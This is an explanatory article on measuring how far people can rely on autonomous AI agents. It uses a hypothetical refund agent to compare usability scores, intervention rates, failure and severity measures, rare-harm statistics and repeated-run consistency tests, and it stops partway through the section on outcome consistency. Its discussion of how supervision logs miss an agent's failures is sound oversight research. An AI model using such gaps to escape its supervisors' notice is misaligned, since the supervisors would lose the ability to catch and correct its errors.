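# Measuring the trustworthiness of autonomous AI systems

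## Usability, trust and trustworthiness

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that uses tools to take actions in several steps towards a goal. Most software agents run on a language model, a program that produces text and, in an agent, selects each action, such as searching a database, running code, sending a message or making a payment. A self-driving car is also an agent, with steering and brakes as its tools. Both kinds of agent take over work that people used to do, and someone has to decide how closely to watch them. The supervisor is the person who watches the system and can stop or correct it.

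Measuring an agent's trustworthiness means finding out how far people can rightly rely on it for a given task. This is different from measuring whether people like working with it or get their work done faster, which researchers in human-computer interaction have done for decades. To illustrate the difference, suppose a retailer gives an agent 1,000 refund requests. For each one, the agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks the refund policy, pays and writes back, while one employee supervises.

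### Usability and its measures

ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (ISO 9241-11, 2018) defines usability as the extent to which specified users can reach specified goals with a system effectively, efficiently and with satisfaction in a specified context of use. Effectiveness is the accuracy and completeness with which they reach those goals. Efficiency is the time, effort, money and materials they use in relation to the results. Satisfaction is how far their physical, cognitive and emotional responses to the system meet their needs and expectations. Usability in this sense is an outcome of use, and ISO states that it is not an attribute of a product, so the same program can be usable for an accountant in an office but not for a courier on a bicycle.

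In a usability test, researchers give people set tasks and watch them work. Task time runs from the start of a task to its end. Completion rate is the share of attempted tasks that people finish. Error rate is the number of mistakes per task, or the share of tasks that contain one, though evaluators sometimes disagree on what counts as a mistake. Researchers usually measure satisfaction with a questionnaire, and the System Usability Scale (SUS) is a very common choice. *Revisiting the Factor Structure of the System Usability Scale* reports that the SUS accounted for 43% of post-test questionnaires in a set of unpublished industrial studies.

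Brooke (1995), in *SUS*, explains how he built the scale at Digital Equipment, a computer manufacturer. He collected 50 candidate statements and had 20 people rate two programs against them, one that everybody found easy and one that was almost impossible to use. He kept the ten statements that drew the most extreme answers. Respondents mark each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements praise the system and the even-numbered ones criticise it, so the scoring reverses the even ones. With *x* for the mark on a statement:

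SUS = 2.5 × [sum over odd statements of (*x* − 1) + sum over even statements of (5 − *x*)]

Each of the ten statements in the System Usability Scale adds between 0 and 4 points, and the sum is multiplied by 2.5 to give a score from 0 to 100. In Brooke's worked example, the contributions add up to 22, which gives a score of 55.

Two of the ten statements, "I felt very confident using the system" and "I thought there was too much inconsistency in this system", capture an impression after a short session, although they sound as if they were about trustworthiness. Brooke's users worked for 20 minutes to an hour before filling in the form. Someone who watches an agent handle ten refunds in that time has about a 5% chance of seeing a fault that affects one request in 200.

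This is not a defect in the scale, given its purpose. Brooke wanted a low-cost, general way to compare a system with its competitors or predecessors, and in *SUS: A Retrospective* he recalls giving the scale away partly so that Digital could compare other organisations' systems with its own. Sauro and Kindlund likewise had product benchmarking in mind when they combined completion, errors, time and satisfaction in *A Method to Standardize Usability Metrics into a Single Score* (2005). ISO lists development, procurement, comparison and marketing as the occasions for evaluating usability. All of these uses involve choosing which design to build, buy or sell. None of these measures was designed to determine whether a supervisor can safely stop watching a system.

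### How far the usability measures agree

If fast work were generally accurate, and satisfied users generally had correct results, task times or satisfaction questionnaires could stand in for an audit. Hornbæk and Law (2007), in *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, examined how closely such measures are related. They identified 386 candidate studies among 2,090 full papers published between 2003 and 2005, asked the researchers for their raw data, and obtained 73 usable data sets. They arranged every measure so that higher meant better, then computed correlations. A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for.

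| Pair | Studies | Average correlation (95% interval) | Variation shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness and efficiency | 54 | .247 ± .059 | 6% |
| Efficiency and satisfaction | 45 | .196 ± .064 | 4% |
| Effectiveness and satisfaction | 39 | .164 ± .062 | 3% |

More than 80% of the studies showed a positive correlation for each pair of measures, but the agreement is weak, and it is weaker still where it would matter most for an agent. Hornbæk and Law separated errors made during the task, such as a wrong click, from errors in the finished result, such as a new bug in edited code. Errors during the task correlated with efficiency at .441, and errors in the result at only .155. This is partly because a wrong click adds time to the task, whereas a wrong result may not. Only six of the studies assessed the quality of the work or asked an expert to judge it, and none showed a significant correlation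 between effectiveness and efficiency.

Participants' ratings of their own accuracy were also a weak guide to their actual accuracy. In six studies that recorded both, the correlation averaged .22, which Hornbæk and Law could not distinguish from zero. Correlations in individual studies ranged from −.23 to .80.

Researchers disagree about how strongly usability measures correlate. Frøkjær, Hertzum and Hornbæk (2000) found a negligible correlation between completion time and solution quality in complex tasks, and criticized 11 of 19 comparable experiments for measuring only one or two of the three aspects of usability. Sauro and Lewis replied to Hornbæk and Law in *Correlations Among Prototypical Usability Metrics* (2009), using data from 90 usability tests. The usual metrics, measured task by task, had correlations between .44 and .60, which Sauro and Lewis took, together with a factor analysis,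 as evidence of general usability. The correlations fell to between .16 and .24 when they replaced the satisfaction ratings for each task with one rating for the whole test.

Much of the dispute is therefore about how finely one measures. It matters little for the refund agent, because even a correlation of .60 leaves 64% of the variation unexplained. A bigger reason for caution is that Hornbæk and Law excluded interfaces for driving and flying, and their studies come from years when people did the tasks themselves. A customer who receives an agent's refund sees only a payment and a polite message, so they are less likely to notice a mistake than a person editing a document.

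### What the refund agent's scores leave out

Suppose the agent closes 980 of the 1,000 requests and passes 20 to an employee. It takes two minutes per request, compared with the fifteen a person took, and customers rate it 4.6 out of 5. A correct refund averages $40, so the retailer owes about $39,200 on the closed requests. But in five of them, the agent refunds a whole bulk order instead of the one damaged item, and pays $4,000 when it should have paid $40. Those five mistakes cost the retailer $19,800, about half of what it owed on all the closed requests.

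None of the scores changes. Each of the five requests has a payment and a closed ticket, so it counts as complete, and the agent handled them as quickly as the rest. The customers who received $3,960 too much have little reason to complain and may well give five stars. If the retailer counted the errors, the rate would be about 0.5%, which looks excellent because an error rate counts a $3,960 mistake the same as a $2 one. But the retailer would have to find the errors first, and a supervisor who checks 50 of the closed requests at random misses all five about 77% of the time.

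Effectiveness includes accuracy, so a retailer who measured accuracy properly would catch this. But that means comparing each payment with what the customer was owed, which is an audit, and completion rates are attractive because they avoid the audit. The ISO standard also separates usability from harm. It defines a use error as something the user does or fails to do, and excludes malfunctions of the system. It defines harm from use as damage to health, safety, finances or the environment, whether the user or somebody else suffers it, and lists avoiding such harm as an outcome alongside usability. Under the standard, a system can therefore be both usable and harmful, and the retailer's $19,800 counts as harm from use.

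### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The supervisor, meanwhile, has watched the agent handle a few hundred refunds correctly and has started to trust it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a wide-ranging review, defines trust as an attitude: a person's expectation that an agent, which may be a machine or another person, will help them reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and leaves them vulnerable. Other scholars use "trust" for a willingness to take a risk, or for the state of being at risk, which Lee and See think invites confusion. They follow a psychological model in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this model, trust is an attitude and reliance is the behaviour of accepting, checking or overriding what the system does.

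How much people trust a system often doesn't match how much they rely on it. Lee and See note that operators may trust an automatic system and still not use it, because they have no time to switch it on or doing so isn't worth the effort. The refund supervisor may have the opposite problem and rely on an agent she doesn't trust. With 1,000 payments to review in one afternoon, she will approve most of them with little scrutiny, whatever she thinks of the agent. Evaluators would need a trust questionnaire to measure her attitude and a log of her approvals to measure her behaviour.

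Trustworthiness is a property of the system. Lee and See plot a person's trust against the automation's actual capability, which represents its trustworthiness. Trust matches capability on the diagonal, points above it represent overtrust, and points below it represent distrust. Lee and See call this match "calibration", which is easy to confuse with confidence calibration, a property of the agent's own estimates. They also consider how specific a person's trust is. The refund agent is reliable on single items but unreliable on bulk orders, which account for most of the money refunded. A supervisor with one overall level of trust in the agent will therefore have the wrong level for bulk orders.

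Parasuraman and Riley (1997) name three ways people go wrong with automation. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to stop monitoring properly. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, often because of false alarms. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a job without regard for the effect on the people left in it. As an example of misuse, Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. Their example of disuse is paper mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

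Appropriate reliance means relying on the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. It depends on the supervisor as well as the agent, and Parasuraman and Riley warn that large differences between individuals make people's use of automation hard to predict. A retailer using the same refund agent could lose $19,800 under one supervisor and almost nothing under another.

### Four measures aimed at trustworthiness

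Published lists of trust measures run well beyond four, but these four each take up a question that time, completion and satisfaction leave open.

- **Intervention rate** is how often a supervisor stops, corrects or reverses the system, per task, turn, hour or mile. It answers how much human rescue the work needed, which a completion rate can hide, since a rescued refund also ends as a closed ticket.
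- **Confidence calibration** is the agreement between the confidence an agent states and its actual success, so that tasks given 80% succeed 80% of the time. It answers whether a supervisor can take the agent's estimates at face value.
- **Behavioural consistency** is how similar the agent's outcomes and actions are when it runs the same task again. It answers whether one good result is a reason to expect the next, because a 98% completion rate could come from a few requests that always fail or from many that fail now and then.
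- **Recovery** is detecting a failure, limiting its damage and returning to a correct state. It answers what happens after the agent has paid $4,000 by mistake: whether it notices and reverses the payment, or closes the ticket.

These questions are closer to the supervisor's decision, but the answers may not be useful. If nobody notices the five bulk refunds, nobody intervenes, and the intervention rate stays low. An agent that misreads bulk orders the same way every time is consistent. An agent that states 99.5% confidence on every payment and gets 99.5% of them right is well calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help the supervisor choose which payments to review.

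### Predictive validity

A measure can therefore address the right question and still fail to forecast harm. Predictive validity is how well a measure forecasts a later outcome, in this case harm or safe operation once the agent is in use. This is a stricter standard than questionnaires usually meet. Brooke claims face validity for the SUS, meaning that its statements appear to be about usability, and reports that it correlates well with another usability questionnaire, but two questionnaires can agree without either one forecasting anything. HRI Scale Database's *System Usability Scale (SUS)* (2025), part of a catalogue of scales for human-robot interaction, records that the original paper reported no test of validity, predictive or otherwise.

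A study of predictive validity needs a measure taken before the outcome it is meant to predict. If the retailer calculates its intervention rate after discovering the overpayments, the rate will reflect the supervisor's increased vigilance in response to them. The agent should also stay the same between the measurement and the outcome, or researchers should track its changes, because one version's score may not apply to the next.

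Judging an agent's trustworthiness from its record requires knowing how much the agent did and under what conditions. Five wrong refunds in 1,000 requests is a much worse record than five in 100,000. Supervision also matters, because five wrong refunds under a supervisor who checks everything are not equivalent to five under one who checks nothing. A good supervisor prevents harm that the agent would otherwise have caused. Without this information, a risky agent under close supervision can look safer than a reliable one that works alone.

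Testing whether a measure predicts harm also requires recording harm afterwards, independently of the measure. If the retailer counts as harmful only the payments that its supervisor reversed, the intervention rate will appear to predict harm perfectly, because the two are the same number. The retailer could instead identify harmful payments by auditing the bank records.

The study also needs many agents, or many deployments of one. A single retailer provides only one score and one loss, which isn't enough to calculate a correlation. With forty retailers, a researcher could score each agent in January, log its requests and supervision until June, audit the payments, and see whether the agents with better scores lost less money per thousand requests. Even this is hard when harm is rare. An agent that handles 1,000 requests without a bad payment could still have a true failure rate of up to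 about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To lower that bound to 0.01%, the retailer would need to audit roughly 30,000 consecutive requests and find no failures.

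## Which measures are proposed, and what an intervention count can show

About two decades before software agents came into wide use, roboticists were measuring how much human attention an autonomous machine needs. User researchers and reliability engineers have since proposed measures for agents. Their lists overlap a good deal but use different terms.

### Robotics: how long a robot can work unattended

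In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Olsen and Goodrich treat human attention as the scarce resource. Their basic measure of autonomy is neglect tolerance, which is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Their example is a simple robot that travels in a compass direction set by the user and stops at a rock or tree. If performance means speed towards a target, the robot's neglect tolerance is the time it runs before stopping. Denser obstacles shorten that time, so a measured value describes a robot in a particular setting.

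Interaction effort is, roughly, the time a person spends on the robot each time it needs help. Most of the effort is mental. The person has to choose which robot to attend to, work out what situation it is in, plan what it should do next and turn the plan into commands. Olsen and Goodrich combine the two measures:

Attention demand = interaction effort / (interaction effort + neglect tolerance)

If a supervisor spends one minute instructing a robot that then works acceptably for nine, the robot's attention demand is 0.1, and she has 90% of her time for other things. In principle she could run ten such robots at once, a number that Olsen and Goodrich call fan-out. In practice she would manage fewer, because she would have to work out a new situation each time she switched robots.

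A higher neglect tolerance isn't always an improvement. Slowing the simple robot down raises it, since the robot takes longer to reach the next tree. Neglect tolerance is also hard to measure. Olsen and Goodrich found that users often step in before the robot stops, such as when they see it heading into a dead end. Users who distrust the robot step in much sooner. A neglect tolerance measured with real users therefore reflects their trust as well as the robot's ability.

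In *Common Metrics for Human-Robot Interaction* (2006), Steinfeld, Fong and colleagues looked for measures that different laboratories could share. They use "intervention" only for an unplanned interaction, and suggest counting interventions per unit of time and recording how long each one takes and how well it works. They also measure intervention response time, the delay between a problem and the operator's action. It has four parts: the time it takes for the robot's request to reach the operator, for her to notice it, for her to work out what to do, and for her to do it. An evaluator who records only the total can't tell whether a delay came from a slow network or from an alert that is hard to notice.

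Two of their other suggestions anticipate later work on agents. One is to count the interruptions that operators rate as non-critical. The other is to measure how well a robot can assess its own limits, including whether it detects, isolates and recovers from its faults. Norton, Steinfeld, Yanco and colleagues (2022) later proposed metrics for a robot's assessment of its own proficiency and for how well people understand that assessment.

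Steinfeld and colleagues also turn interventions into a score. If a robot designed for full autonomy completes its task but needs a person 20% of the time, they call it 80% effective. This works for a robot that stops in front of a tree, because anyone can see that it has stopped. But a refund agent that pays the wrong amount carries on to the next request. If nobody is watching, nobody intervenes, and the same calculation would score the agent at 100%.

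### User research: Yocco's four measures

In *Beyond Generative* (January 2026), Yocco, a user researcher at the business software company ServiceNow, applies this kind of counting to software agents. Writing for designers and product managers, he proposes the intervention rate and three other measures. The first is the number of unintended actions per 1,000 tasks, meaning actions the user neither wanted nor expected. The second is the undo rate, which is how often users reverse something the agent has done. The third is time to resolution, which is how long it takes the user to correct an error or the agent to recover from it.

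The undo rate overlaps with the intervention rate, because reversing an action is one way of intervening. Yocco recommends asking users why they clicked undo, with a choice of three answers: the agent got a fact wrong, it lacked context, or the user preferred to do the job themselves. Their answers separate errors from personal preference, which is weak evidence about the agent's reliability.

Yocco's follow-up article, *Designing For Agentic AI* (February 2026), adds targets for these measures. It says users should accept more than 85% of the agent's plans without editing them. If they take over more than 10% of the plans they see, the team should review the model. If they reverse more than 5% of the agent's actions on one kind of task, the team should switch off automation for that task. Yocco describes the targets as representative benchmarks to adjust for the risk of each domain, and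 he does not link them to data on harm.

The follow-up also proposes a "calibration score", the correlation between the agent's stated confidence and the rate at which users accept its work. This differs from confidence calibration, which compares stated confidence with how often the work succeeds. If users approve anything labelled 95% and check anything labelled 60% more closely, the score will be high even if the agent assigns the labels at random.

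### Dependability engineering: failures, repairs and severity

In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) borrow a practice from engineers who certify pumps or aircraft parts, who start by defining failure. They hold that a claim about an agent's reliability needs such a definition, a description of the conditions of use, and evidence gathered under those conditions. Their definition covers unacceptable processes as well as wrong results, so an agent that reaches the right answer through an unauthorised action has failed. An agent that recognises its reasoning is incomplete and hands the case to a person has behaved reliably, but a plain count of human involvement could score that handover against it.

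The failure rate is the number of failures divided by exposure, which for agents might be hours of work or the number of tool calls. Pan and colleagues complain that organisations rarely record exposure, without which failure counts can't be turned into rates. They also record the average time to detect a failure separately from the average time to repair it. An error that takes a minute to fix is very different if it first goes unnoticed for a month. Their list of reliability dimensions draws on metrics from researchers at Princeton, which also include consistency between runs.

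Severity is how much damage a failure does. Pan and colleagues combine it with frequency in a simple measure of risk:

Risk ≈ probability of a violation × average severity of a violation

The refund agent overpaid by $3,960 on each of five requests in 1,000, so its risk is 0.005 × $3,960, or $19.80 per request. Another agent might overpay by $2 on 50 requests in 1,000. Its error rate is ten times as high, but its risk is only 10 cents per request. Pan and colleagues warn that agents' failures are often mostly harmless, with a few catastrophic ones. In that case the average is unstable, because a single additional overpayment of $40,000 would triple the first agent's estimated risk.

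### How the proposals compare with usability measures

Most of these measures closely resemble ones used in usability testing. They differ mainly in when timing starts, whose mistakes they count, and whether they weight all mistakes equally.

| Measure | Proposed by | Nearest usability measure | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect tolerance | Olsen and Goodrich | Task time | Times acceptable work without attention; a longer time is usually better |
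| Interaction effort | Olsen and Goodrich | Effort, as part of efficiency | Covers only the effort of directing the system |
| Intervention rate | Steinfeld and colleagues; Yocco | Completion rate | Separates tasks that a person rescued from tasks that needed no rescue |
| Intervention response time | Steinfeld and colleagues | Task time | Starts when the system has a problem or asks for help |
| Unintended actions per 1,000 tasks | Yocco | Error rate | Counts the agent's mistakes, where usability tests count the user's |
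| Undo rate | Yocco | Error rate | Includes only what users notice and choose to reverse |
| Time to resolution | Yocco | Task time | Covers correction and recovery only |
| Failure rate | Pan and colleagues | Error rate | Requires a definition of failure, conditions of use and a measure of exposure |
| Time to detect and repair | Pan and colleagues | Task time | Includes the period before anyone notices |
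| Severity | Pan and colleagues | Error rate | Weights each error by its damage |

### What published evaluations measure

Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues (2025), in *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims*, reviewed what researchers and companies report when they evaluate agents. They searched for work published between January 2023 and April 2025, screened 138 papers and kept 84. Two reviewers then marked whether each of the 84 papers contained at least one measure of each kind.

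| Kind of measure | Share of papers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | 83% | Task success, speed, use of computing resources |
| Safety and governance | 53% | Failure rates, error recovery, fairness audits |
| Human-centred | 30% | Trust, satisfaction, workload |
| Economic | 30% | Cost savings, return on investment |
| Both technical and human-centred | 15% | |
| Any measurement over time | 5% | |

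The last row matters most for predictive validity, because only about four of the 84 papers followed anything over time.

The 53% for safety offers limited reassurance because a paper needed only one qualifying measure, which could be a fairness audit or an explainability metric rather than a failure rate. A paper could also count as human-centred if a language model had simulated the users' satisfaction. The checklist has no question about interventions or repeated runs, so the review can't show how many papers used those measures.

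The percentages are also rough. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues report technical measures in 96% of academic papers and 87% of industry papers, but in 83% of papers overall. The overall share can't be lower than the share in both groups, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or use a different base. The broad pattern is easier to believe than the exact numbers, since computing task success is much easier than following users for months.

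The review mainly criticizes technical scores for failing to predict adoption and financial returns. It cites a questionnaire on clinicians' trust that, according to the review, predicts whether they adopt a tool. Predicting adoption is useful to a vendor, but it doesn't show that a tool is safe, because clinicians can adopt an unsafe one.

### When nobody reverses an action

Yocco's intervention rate depends on a rule for deciding when a person has accepted an action. Every action gets an identifier in the log. If the agent books a flight at 9:00 and nobody modifies or reverses the booking by 9:00 the next day, the system marks it as accepted. Yocco calls this measuring "success by silence". The rule covers every action, requires no questionnaire and spares users from confirming each one, which they might do without reading.

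The rule counts all five of the refund agent's bulk refunds as accepted, because neither the overpaid customers nor the busy supervisor reversed them within 24 hours. The accounts department would probably not reconcile the payments until the end of the month.

There are other reasons a user might not undo an action. A user who spots a wrong hotel booking may correct it by phoning the hotel, which leaves the logged action unchanged. Some actions can't be undone. Nobody can recall an email once the recipient has read it, so an agent that sends confidential files to the wrong person could keep an undo rate of zero. Yocco knows that some actions become irreversible and wants the interface to warn users about the deadline, but the acceptance rule doesn't distinguish actions that users couldn't reverse from those they didn't want to reverse.

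An absence of reported problems is weaker evidence when fewer people were looking for them. *Missing data as data*, a paper on what absent reports can reveal, gives the example of burglaries in a city. If 99% of residents report that they have had no burglary, burglary is probably rare, but the evidence is much weaker if only 10% have reported, even if none of them mentions one. An agent's log could record whether anyone opened each action. The retailer could then count refunds that somebody saw and left alone separately from refunds that nobody saw. Even the first count would overstate how many refunds were properly checked, because opening a refund takes less effort than comparing it with the order.

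Drug safety specialists have long worked with similar voluntary reports. Doctors and patients report only some side effects, much as users reverse only some bad actions. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against using the rate of such reports to estimate how common a side effect is. The reports can still alert investigators to a problem, just as undo clicks can alert an agent's developers.

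Yocco does not rely only on whether users intervene. He warns that agents can make it too easy for people to agree to something against their interests, and he suggests checking whether users spend longer on low-confidence plans. His count of unintended actions would also include those that users missed, if somebody could find them. He describes how to log interventions and undo clicks but gives no procedure for finding missed actions.

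### What the intervention rate combines

A little algebra shows how much the intervention rate depends on the supervisor. Let *f* be the share of tasks in which the agent would fail without help, *d* the chance that the supervisor catches a failure, and *a* the chance that she steps in when nothing is wrong. Of all tasks, a share *f* are failures and she catches a fraction *d* of them, which gives *f*·*d*. The other 1 − *f* are going well, and she interrupts a fraction *a* of those. The intervention rate *I*, the share of tasks in which she steps in, is the sum:

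*I* = *f*·*d* + (1 − *f*)·*a*

The share of tasks with a failure that she does not catch is *f*·(1 − *d*). The retailer wants to know this share, but it does not appear in an intervention log.

Consider one agent with two supervisors, each of whom handles 1,000 tasks. The agent fails in 10% of them.

| | Attentive supervisor | Inattentive supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catching a failure (*d*) | 0.9 | 0.3 |
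| Chance of a needless intervention (*a*) | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Failures caught | 90 | 30 |
| Needless interventions | 45 | 9 |
| Intervention rate (*I*) | 0.135 | 0.039 |
| Uncaught failures | 10 (1%) | 70 (7%) |

Under the inattentive supervisor, the intervention rate is 71% lower and there are seven times as many uncaught failures, even though the agent is the same. The method of Steinfeld and colleagues would score the agent as 86.5% effective under the attentive supervisor and 96.1% effective under the inattentive one. If every intervention corrects the task, 99% of tasks actually end correctly under the attentive supervisor and 93% under the inattentive one.

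Yocco's 5% limit on reversed actions gives an equally perverse result if both supervisors intervene by clicking undo. The retailer would switch off automation for the attentive supervisor, who reverses 13.5% of actions, and leave it running for the inattentive one, who reverses 3.9%. Asking why they clicked undo would help, since it could show that a third of the attentive supervisor's interventions were needless. But even without those, her rate would be 9%, which is still above the limit.

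Very different agents can produce the same intervention rate. Rearranging the formula gives *f* = (*I* − *a*)/(*d* − *a*), so calculating the failure rate requires knowing both *d* and *a*. An intervention rate of 3.9% could come from an agent that fails in about 2% of tasks under a supervisor who catches 90% of the failures and needlessly interrupts 2% of good tasks. About 0.2% of tasks would contain an uncaught failure. The same rate could also come from an agent that fails in 36% of tasks under a supervisor who catches 10% of the failures and needlessly interrupts 0.5% of good tasks. In that case, about 32% of tasks would contain an uncaught failure.

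The measure is more useful for comparisons over time if supervision stays the same. When *d* and *a* are constant, every percentage point added to the failure rate raises the intervention rate by *d* − *a* points. That is 0.85 points for the attentive supervisor, enough to show up in a reasonably large log, and 0.29 for the inattentive one. But supervision tends to change with trust, as Olsen and Goodrich saw when users who distrusted the robot stepped in sooner. If the retailer's supervisor relaxes after months of good results, the intervention rate can fall even if the agent gets worse. The same ambiguity affects disengagement reports for self-driving cars and logs of how often programmers interrupt coding agents.

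Pan and colleagues avoid part of the problem by measuring undetected high-severity actions separately from unnecessary overrides. These correspond to *f*·(1 − *d*) and (1 − *f*)·*a*, except that the first covers only serious failures. That restriction matters because a supervisor's chance of catching a failure may depend on its severity. A supervisor who catches every misspelt name but misses every bulk order can have a high average *d* while preventing almost none of the financial loss.

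### Finding the failures that supervisors miss

The most direct remedy is to audit random tasks, including those where the supervisor did nothing. The auditor should not know whether the supervisor intervened. The log must also record what the agent was about to do when the supervisor stopped it. Otherwise, the auditor can't tell a necessary intervention from a needless one.

In the inattentive supervisor's case, the retailer could review all 39 interventions and find that 30 prevented a real failure. That would show that the agent fails in at least 3% of tasks. The retailer could then audit 200 of the 961 tasks that she left alone. If 15 of them, or 7.5%, contain a failure, the 961 probably contain about 72. Adding the 30 that she caught gives 102 failures in 1,000 tasks, so *f* is about 10%. She caught 30 of the 102, so *d* is about 0.29. She intervened needlessly in nine of the roughly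 898 good tasks, so *a* is about 1%.

When an audit of 200 tasks finds 15 failures, the true failure rate among the unreviewed tasks could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 12%. That range is wide, but it rules out the agent that fails in 2% of tasks and the one that fails in 36%, which the intervention rate could not do.

Other data can help estimate parts of the formula. A company could estimate *d* by adding known errors to the supervisor's queue and counting how many she catches, although invented errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. It could also have two people check the same tasks independently. If one finds 30 failures, the other finds 40, and 12 appear on both lists, the total is probably about 30 × 40 / 12, or 100. That estimate will be too low if both people tend to find the same easy failures and miss the same hard ones. Bank reconciliations and customer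 complaints later reveal some of the failures that both people missed.

### The statistics of rare harm

Random audits work well when the agent fails in 10% of tasks, but serious harm is usually far rarer, and an audit may find none. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to judging the harms of medical treatments, advises checking any claim that no harm occurred by asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

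The answer to how many leads to a simple rule. If each trial fails with probability *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n*·ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the bound is:

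*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the guide recommends it for samples larger than 30. It gives the 0.3% bound for an agent with 1,000 clean refunds.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied this to self-driving cars. American drivers had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million) to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015 without a fatal crash. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a death rate up to about 210 times the human one.

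The 275 million miles are a minimum, because they assume a fleet that never kills anyone. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distance needed to estimate a failure rate to within 20%, which takes about 96 failures, however common or rare they are. If the cars kill people at the same rate as human drivers, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. An audit of an AI agent also needs about 96 failures, which takes 960 tasks if the agent fails in 10% of them, but 19,200 if it fails in 0.5%.

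More frequent events require less data to study. Americans reported 77 injuries and 190 crashes per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three the failure-free distances are about 3.9 million and 1.6 million miles. Interventions are more frequent still, and a fleet or an agent can accumulate thousands of them in a period with no serious harm. This is a large part of their appeal as evidence. But even a precise intervention rate is a mixture of *f*, *d* and *a*, and more data won't separate them.

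Kalra and Paddock describe how car developers deal with part of this. After a test driver takes over, engineers can assess what the car would have done on its own and whether it would have crashed, which separates needed interventions from needless ones. This method can't reveal failures that the driver missed. Those that lead to a crash are hard to overlook, but a wrong refund can go unnoticed in the accounts for months.

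Missed failures also raise the upper bound given by the rule of three. If a check catches only a fraction *d* of failures, each task produces a recorded failure with probability *p*·*d*, so *n* tasks without a recorded failure give an upper bound of 3/(*n*·*d*) for *p*. The inattentive supervisor's *d* is 0.3, so a thousand such tasks give a bound of 1% instead of 0.3%.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and that the agent stays the same. Pan and colleagues warn that a change to the model, its instructions or its tools can invalidate earlier evidence. An agent that handles 1,000 tasks a day would need 300 days without serious harm to show that such harm occurs in fewer than one task in 100,000, and its developer is likely to have updated it well before then. Independence is just as hard to ensure. Suppose the retailer's 1,000 requests fall into 50 types, and the agent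 either handles every request of a type correctly or gets them all wrong. A clean record then amounts to only 50 trials, so the upper bound on the share of types it gets wrong is about 6%. If the agent's results vary between attempts, it may still fail on a type of request that it has handled correctly so far.

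## Repeated-run tests of behavioural consistency

An agent may handle a request correctly one day and get the same request wrong the next. Testers can find out how often this happens by giving it the request several times from the same starting point and comparing the results. Unlike an intervention count, such a test doesn't depend on how closely a supervisor was watching, and developers can run it before anyone uses the agent.

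### Why the same agent gives different results

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible token, and software then draws one at random, favouring the more probable ones. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same request should always produce the same text.

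In practice, setting the temperature to zero doesn't make an agent's results fully repeatable. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, did this for every model that allowed it, and the results still varied. They attribute the variation to how the hardware does arithmetic. Computers round numbers after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on how the chip schedules its work and on how many other requests the server is processing. The differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally probable.

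One changed token can greatly affect what an agent does, because it may alter a search, which then returns different documents and leads to a different next action. The agent's environment also varies between runs, since a web page may change or a customer may word the same complaint differently.

### pass@k and pass^k

Testers summarise repeated runs in two ways. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. It suits work where someone can check several attempts and keep a good one, such as writing a program that has to pass a set of tests. Pass^k is the probability that all *k* runs succeed. This is the relevant figure for refunds, because the retailer can't issue a refund several times and choose the best result.

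pass^k came into agent testing in 2024 with τ-bench, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) in which the agent works in customer service. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*, the original release has 115 tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline. The agent receives a policy document and tools for looking up and changing orders or bookings. A second language model plays the customer, working from a description that the agent can't see. At the end, the scoring software compares the database with the correct final state, much as an auditor would compare each refund with what the customer was owed.

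If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p*, and the runs are independent, then for that task:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^k = *p*^*k*

A benchmark's overall score is the average over its tasks. Suppose two agents both succeed in 80% of runs. Agent A always solves the same 80% of the tasks and always fails the others. Agent B solves each task with probability 0.8.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
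|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass@5 | 0.80 | 0.9997 |
| pass^5 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

The two agents have the same average success rate but need different supervision. Running each type of request once is enough to find the 20% that agent A can't handle, and the retailer can send those to an employee. Agent B may fail on any request, including one it handled correctly in testing.

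### Outcome consistency

The last row of the table is a measure from Rabanser and colleagues. Let *p̂* be the share of an agent's runs on one task that succeed:

Outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2*p̂* − 1)²

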